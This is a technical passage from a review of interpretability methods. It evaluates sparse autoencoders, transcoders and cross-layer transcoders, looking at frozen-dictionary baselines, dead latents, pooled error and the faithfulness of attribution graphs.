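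The test is severe because the features are crowded into 100 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.1. With 20 features of strength 1 active, a readout along an inactive feature's direction typically picks up interference of $\sqrt{20} \times 0.1 \approx 0.45$. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the same 20 features would produce about 0.09.

The ranking of designs also depends on the setup. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and again found that TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who designed the benchmark, found that Matryoshka recovered features better than the four other designs they tried, which did not include plain TopK. The two groups used different recovery scores and training settings, so we can't tell from their results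 which design is best.

Both groups agree that how well a dictionary reconstructs activations is a poor indicator of how well it recovers the underlying features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, Matching Pursuit dictionaries had the best explained variance but recovered features poorly. When the features were packed into fewer dimensions, these dictionaries explained more variance but recovered the features less well. The activations still contained the information, since supervised linear probes detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score of 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the best dictionary's latents.

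### Frozen dictionaries on real activations

In a real language model nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomized parts of the dictionary. They compared fully trained dictionaries with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the rest of the dictionary trains.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder train.
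- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The baselines were trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with 32 latents per dimension. In the main comparison, they score 0.79 for explained variance, against 0.85 for the fully trained dictionaries. The corresponding scores are 0.87 and 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 for classification with a single latent, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing.

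However, no single baseline in the detailed results gets all of these scores. The table gives BatchTopK results at an L0 of 160 for layer 12 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama.

| Dictionary | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: one-latent classifier | Gemma: editing | Llama: explained variance | Llama: one-latent classifier | Llama: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
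| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The headline 0.69 comes from a frozen decoder, which explains far less variance than the trained dictionary. The 0.79 and 0.73 come from soft-frozen decoders. In 30 comparisons across both models, two designs and all the frozen variants, the fully trained dictionary had significantly higher explained variance in all 30, a better one-latent classifier in 21 and better editing in 20. With only three seeds per dictionary, the remaining comparisons are too weak to show that the scores are equal.

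Each score also needs its own baseline. The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact, such as a city's country, and how often it leaves other facts alone, such as the language spoken there. Edits that never changed anything would therefore score 0.5. On one Llama layer, the editing score barely distinguishes good dictionaries from useless ones. A JumpReLU dictionary with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance there but still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

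The soft-frozen BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.88 for interpretability on Gemma and the fully trained one scored 0.90, each from a single run. Chanin found that two single runs of a similar test must differ by about 0.016 to be distinguishable from noise, so this gap is barely measurable. A latent's activation pattern comes from its encoder, which trains freely when only the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The soft-frozen dictionary's score therefore shows that latents can be interpretable without well-placed decoder directions, but not that random activation patterns are equally interpretable.

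TopK dictionaries showed the same pattern on Gemma, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to real activations. The evidence for this is weak, because if the scores don't measure whether a dictionary has found the true features, a small gap in them doesn't show that TopK missed those features.

The abstract of an earlier version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The evidence in the later version better supports its narrower claim that current metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

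### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen results are the closest to the fully trained ones, but a minimum cosine of 0.8 leaves considerable room for learning. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction, training can choose

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $r$. The learned part holds 36% of the squared length. In 2,304 dimensions almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to $r$, so training can set $u$ to roughly the feature's direction and reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02.

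Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the allowed range of any of the 73,728 latents is below $10^{-315}$. So no latent is likely to align exactly with the feature, but a dictionary can represent it without exact alignment. If several latents learn the same $u$, their random parts partly cancel. One such latent can reconstruct 36% of the feature's squared length, four together 69%, and ten 85%. Soft-frozen dictionaries could therefore learn features collectively, but nobody has checked whether they do.

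Tightening the constraint shows how much the learned part matters. The table gives results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, with starting directions drawn uniformly at random.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Squared length free to change | Explained variance | One-latent classifier | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
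| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No constraint | 100% | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that the classifier and editing scores change little between 0.80 and 0.95. The step from fully frozen to 0.95 is more informative, because freeing a tenth of the squared length closes 62% of the gap in explained variance and 75% of the gap in editing. The objection is largely right for these two scores, since a soft-frozen decoder does well on them mainly through what it learns. Classifier accuracy does not improve with the extra freedom, which makes sense because the classifier uses the latent's value, not its decoder direction.

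Korznikov and colleagues chose 0.8 because of what they observed in a JumpReLU run. After 5% of training, explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions were still close to their starting points. They suspect that dictionaries get most of their performance from small adjustments to random directions.

Retraining with another seed can test this idea. Two soft-frozen latents that learned the same feature from different starting directions would have a cosine similarity of only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 setting, about half the latents had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in nearly all the other runs. Those latents must have moved much further from their random starts than a soft-frozen decoder allows.

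### Choosing a control

The right control depends on the statistic and on what the researcher wants to conclude from it.

| Statistic | Control | What a similar result would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Dead fraction, densities and FVU | Random network with matched weight sizes | Using the number alone as evidence of learned computation |
| Seed sharing | Two dictionaries for the same random network | Treating recurrence alone as evidence of learned computation |
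| Interpretability and classifier scores | Random network, and a frozen encoder on the trained network | Crediting the score to the network's training, or to learned activation patterns |
| Spliced loss and causal editing | Frozen decoder on the trained network | Crediting the score to learned decoder directions |
| Any score used as evidence of true features | Artificial data with known features | Assuming that a good score means the features were found |

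The random network should get the same text, dictionary settings and training budget as the trained one. For scores that depend on the dictionary, testing saved copies of the dictionary from early in training is an extra check that takes little extra compute. Chanin found that scores on SCR and TPP, the two tests of whether latents separate concepts, fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents at a time, so a barely trained dictionary would score better than a finished one.

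A gap between the trained and random networks shows that training changed the activations, but it doesn't show that training added features. In Pythia-160M, for example, training made the first principal component dominate the variance in the middle layers, which alone could produce a gap in the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

When the trained and random networks have matching average scores, that score cannot distinguish them, but the trained network may still have latents that the random one lacks, as the token entropy results show. Researchers can look for these latents by comparing the whole distribution of scores, or by testing for properties that no single token reveals.

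Artificial data can show that a method fails even under favourable assumptions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because its features are directions by construction. A design that can't recover them is very unlikely to work on a language model. Success on the benchmark would tell us less, since nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated, or whether all of them are directions.

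## Reading the same statistics for transcoders

A transcoder's training report lists the same statistics as an SAE's, but a transcoder computes its latents from an MLP's input $x$ and uses them to reconstruct the MLP's output $y$. A high FVU can therefore have two causes. The output may not be a sparse sum of directions, which would also limit an SAE trained on $y$. Or it may be a sparse sum, but a linear map of $x$ followed by a threshold cannot determine when each direction is needed.

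Suppose an MLP reads two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. It writes the vector $v$ when they differ and nothing when they match. An SAE trained on the output needs one latent, with decoder direction $v$, and has an FVU of 0. A transcoder with one latent can't reproduce the output, because no straight line separates the two points where $a$ and $b$ differ from the two where they match. At best, it can fire on one of the inputs where they differ and use its bias to write $v/3$ on the other three, which leaves two thirds of the variance unexplained.

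Two latents that both write $v$, $\text{ReLU}(a-b-1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$, solve the problem. In an SAE, two latents with the same decoder direction would look like a split feature, but here the computation requires both. More inputs can require many more latents. If the MLP writes $v$ when an odd number of ten inputs equal +1, the SAE still needs one latent, while a transcoder whose ReLU latents never fire together needs 512.

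A researcher can estimate how much of the error comes from the encoder by keeping the transcoder's decoder and using $y$ to choose the active latents, for example with gradient pursuit. If the error drops sharply, the decoder directions were adequate and the encoder was the main source of the error.

### Comparisons with SAEs on the same model

Predicting an MLP's output from its input can also be easier than reconstructing the output from itself, as an SAE does. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, of which only the 8 with the largest values stay active, so the MLP's output is a sum of 8 known vectors. A transcoder has the same form, so one exists that reproduces the MLP exactly. On the middle layer, a transcoder of the same width and sparsity reached a normalized squared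 error of 0.010, compared with 0.038 for an SAE trained on the output. The average cosine between each neuron's output vector and the nearest decoder direction was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE.

The transcoder probably did better because its input determines exactly which neurons fire. The SAE has to infer which 8 of 8,192 overlapping directions produced a sum in only 256 dimensions. Ordinary MLPs are not built this way, so the result doesn't show which method works better on them.

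Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) developed transcoders to trace circuits through MLPs and compared them with SAEs by L0 and spliced loss. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) made a broader comparison of TopK dictionaries trained on MLPs. They also tested skip transcoders, which add a linear term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to the output. In the table, interpretability is accuracy on a marked-token test like the one Heap and colleagues used, where guessing scores 50%.

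| Model | $k$ | Interpretability: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | Loss increase: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

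Plain transcoders had more interpretable latents than SAEs but damaged Pythia's predictions more. Their loss also rose when $k$ doubled, although extra latents should lower it, so small differences in the loss columns are weak evidence. The interpretability gap is large and consistent, but such scores can be high even for networks with random weights. Density histograms barely differed between SAEs and skip transcoders.

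Paulo and colleagues suggest a reason why plain transcoders perform poorly. While a given set of $k$ latents is active, the transcoder is a linear map of rank at most $k$ plus a constant. An MLP is also roughly linear around a given input, but usually with much higher rank. The skip term supplies the missing rank. However, the FVU of a skip transcoder then partly reflects variance that a plain linear map could explain without the dictionary. A researcher should therefore fit a linear regression from $x$ to $y$ and report its FVU as a baseline.

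### What a dead latent means in a transcoder

Whether a transcoder latent fires depends on the input, but whether firing helps depends on the output. Let $d_i$ be the latent's decoder direction, with unit length, $z_i$ its value, and $e$ the error that the other latents leave. Firing changes the squared error by

$$z_i^2 - 2 z_i\, d_i \cdot e,$$

so it helps only if $d_i \cdot e$ is greater than $z_i/2$.

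A large constant offset in $x$ can kill latents in a transcoder, just as it does in an SAE. Paulo and colleagues initialize the decoder bias to the mean output, but their transcoder does not subtract that bias before encoding, so this cannot correct an offset in the input. The researcher has to subtract the mean of $x$ or set the encoder bias to cancel the offset.

Latents that fire normally at first can still die if the output $y$ varies in only a few directions. A random decoder direction then has little overlap with the error, so firing usually makes the reconstruction worse. Training pushes the latent's value down, possibly until it stops firing. SAEs partly avoid this by initializing each decoder direction parallel to its encoder direction, so that a latent that fires strongly on $x$ also outputs something resembling $x$. The same initialization may not help in a transcoder, because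 $y$ need not resemble $x$.

A researcher has to check the offset of $x$ and the effective rank of $x$ and $y$. A latent can also die because the MLP's output doesn't depend on the input pattern the latent detects, even if the network represents that pattern clearly and uses it elsewhere. A transcoder's dead fraction is therefore even weaker evidence of how much the network represents than an SAE's is.

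Wang and colleagues applied active subspace initialization, which reduced dead latents in SAEs, to Lorsa, which replaces an attention sublayer with many sparsely active units. They initialized each unit's input direction in the main subspace of one original attention head, then passed it through that head's weights to get the output direction, so the two matched from the start. This sharply reduced the number of dead units and improved reconstruction. They leave MLP transcoders to future work. The benefit may be smaller there, since MLP outputs have a much higher effective rank than attention outputs in most layers.

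### Cross-layer transcoders and pooled error

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers all of a network's MLPs at once. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $a^{m}$ contains the values of the latents that read at layer $m$, the reconstruction at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{m \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{m \to \ell}\, a^{m}.$$

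Training minimises the squared error summed over layers, $\sum_\ell \lVert y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell \rVert^2$. Layers with large outputs dominate this sum unless the researcher rescales the outputs first. Suppose the MLP outputs have a variance of 1 in one layer and 100 in another, and the CLT leaves 50% of the variance unexplained in the first layer and 10% in the second. The pooled FVU is $(0.5 + 10)/101 \approx 10\%$, while the average of the two layers' FVUs is 30%. Lowering the second layer's FVU by one percentage point reduces the loss by 1, as much as lowering the first layer's FVU from 100% to 0%.

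Differences of this size occur in practice. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that the typical size of MLP outputs in an image generator varies about 13-fold across layers, data streams and generation steps. With plain squared error, errors on the largest outputs would count about 170 times as much as errors on the smallest at equal reconstruction quality, so the paper normalises by variance.

Rescaling by length differs slightly from rescaling by variance. If two layers' outputs have the same typical length but one layer's outputs have a large constant mean, that layer's outputs have less variance, so its FVU has less weight in the loss.

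Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs on two Anthropic models. The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, a normalized error of about 11.5% and an L0 of 88. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, an error of 21.7% and an L0 of 235. The errors are averaged over layers, but L0 counts the active latents in all layers together. The research model's CLT has 17 layers, so on average only about five latents per layer are active on each token. But the reconstruction of a late layer can use latents from every earlier layer, so neither the total nor the per-layer L0 is comparable with the L0 of an ordinary SAE.

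### Dead latents and sparsity by layer

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four CLT designs, each with 32,768 latents per layer, on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. Per-Layer TopK activates 10 latents in every layer. Cross-Layer TopK selects 360 across all layers, ranking each latent by its value times the combined length of its decoder vectors. Cross-Layer BatchTopK selects across layers and tokens during training, then uses fixed thresholds. The researchers trained all four on outputs rescaled to the same typical length in every layer, and counted a latent as dead if it had not fired for about 8.2 million tokens.

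| Design | L0, whole model | FVU, average over layers | Dead latents | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | – | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The language model and corpus were the same, so the difference between 3% and 41% dead latents comes from how the dictionaries were trained. Zhuo and colleagues found that many JumpReLU latents died if sparsity increased too quickly, and that the result was sensitive to the penalty's strength.

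FVU varies widely between layers, which the average doesn't show. With 10 latents in every layer, FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15–19 and below 4% in the last. Cross-Layer TopK gave 12–14 latents to most of layers 10–22 but only 0.9 to layer 36. It lowered the FVU in 27 layers and raised it in the last nine.

The 0.9 does not mean that the last MLP computes little, because earlier latents can also write to layer 36. Reusing a latent that is already active adds nothing to L0, which creates an incentive to move latents towards early layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested this on GPT-2 by training a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders, both with JumpReLU and a loss summed over layers. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active latents as later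 ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The concentration in early layers therefore comes from the CLT design, not from the activations alone.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Researchers use CLTs mainly to build attribution graphs that run from the tokens of a prompt to a prediction. The CLT's reconstruction is imperfect, so the graph includes an error node for each layer and token, containing the difference $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$. Error nodes influence later nodes but have no incoming connections, so a path traced back from the prediction ends when it reaches one.

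The graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, however poor the CLT is, when the error nodes are included and the attention patterns are held fixed. A harder test replaces the MLPs with the CLT and leaves out the errors. In this test, the 18-layer model with the largest CLT had the same most likely next token as the original model on about half of the test prompts.

The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight on nodes that affect the prediction more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the prediction that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. It can be much lower than the completeness score because losses to error nodes compound along a path. If 90% of the influence comes from non-error nodes at each of five steps, only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ can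 be traced back to the prompt, so a graph with a completeness score near 0.9 can have a replacement score near 0.6.

A lower FVU doesn't guarantee a better graph. JumpReLU had the highest FVU of the four designs Zhuo and colleagues compared but the second-highest replacement score, which they attribute to its larger number of active latents. Error can also be concentrated on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku refused a malware request disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

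### Accurate reconstruction by a different computation

Even an FVU of zero would not show that a transcoder computes the output as the network does. Lange and colleagues demonstrated this with a two-layer network that checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$, where each input is +1 or −1. The first layer computes

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\ \ \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\ \ \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\ \ \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

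The second layer adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies another ReLU. A CLT trained on all 16 inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly with every second-layer latent inactive, even though the network cannot produce the answer without its second layer. The CLT's first-layer latents activated on whole combinations of inputs and directly produced the second layer's output.

The two computations can differ on other inputs. One such lookup table sums $\text{ReLU}(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3)$ over the four choices of signs and is correct on all 16 training inputs. But for $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$, the network outputs 1 and the lookup table outputs 0, a difference that can't be detected from FVU measured on the training inputs.

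Shortcuts can even improve the replacement score, because shorter paths pass through fewer error nodes. For an analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven steps through Copenhagen latents with per-layer transcoders, while the CLT collapsed the chain into latents at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the network really builds up the representation over several layers, the graph leaves out those steps.

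Interventions are a better test. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in the 18-layer model and in its CLT-based replacement, with the error terms and attention patterns held fixed. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the models diverged further with each layer. Larger CLTs reconstructed the activations better, but their responses to the interventions matched the model's slightly less well.
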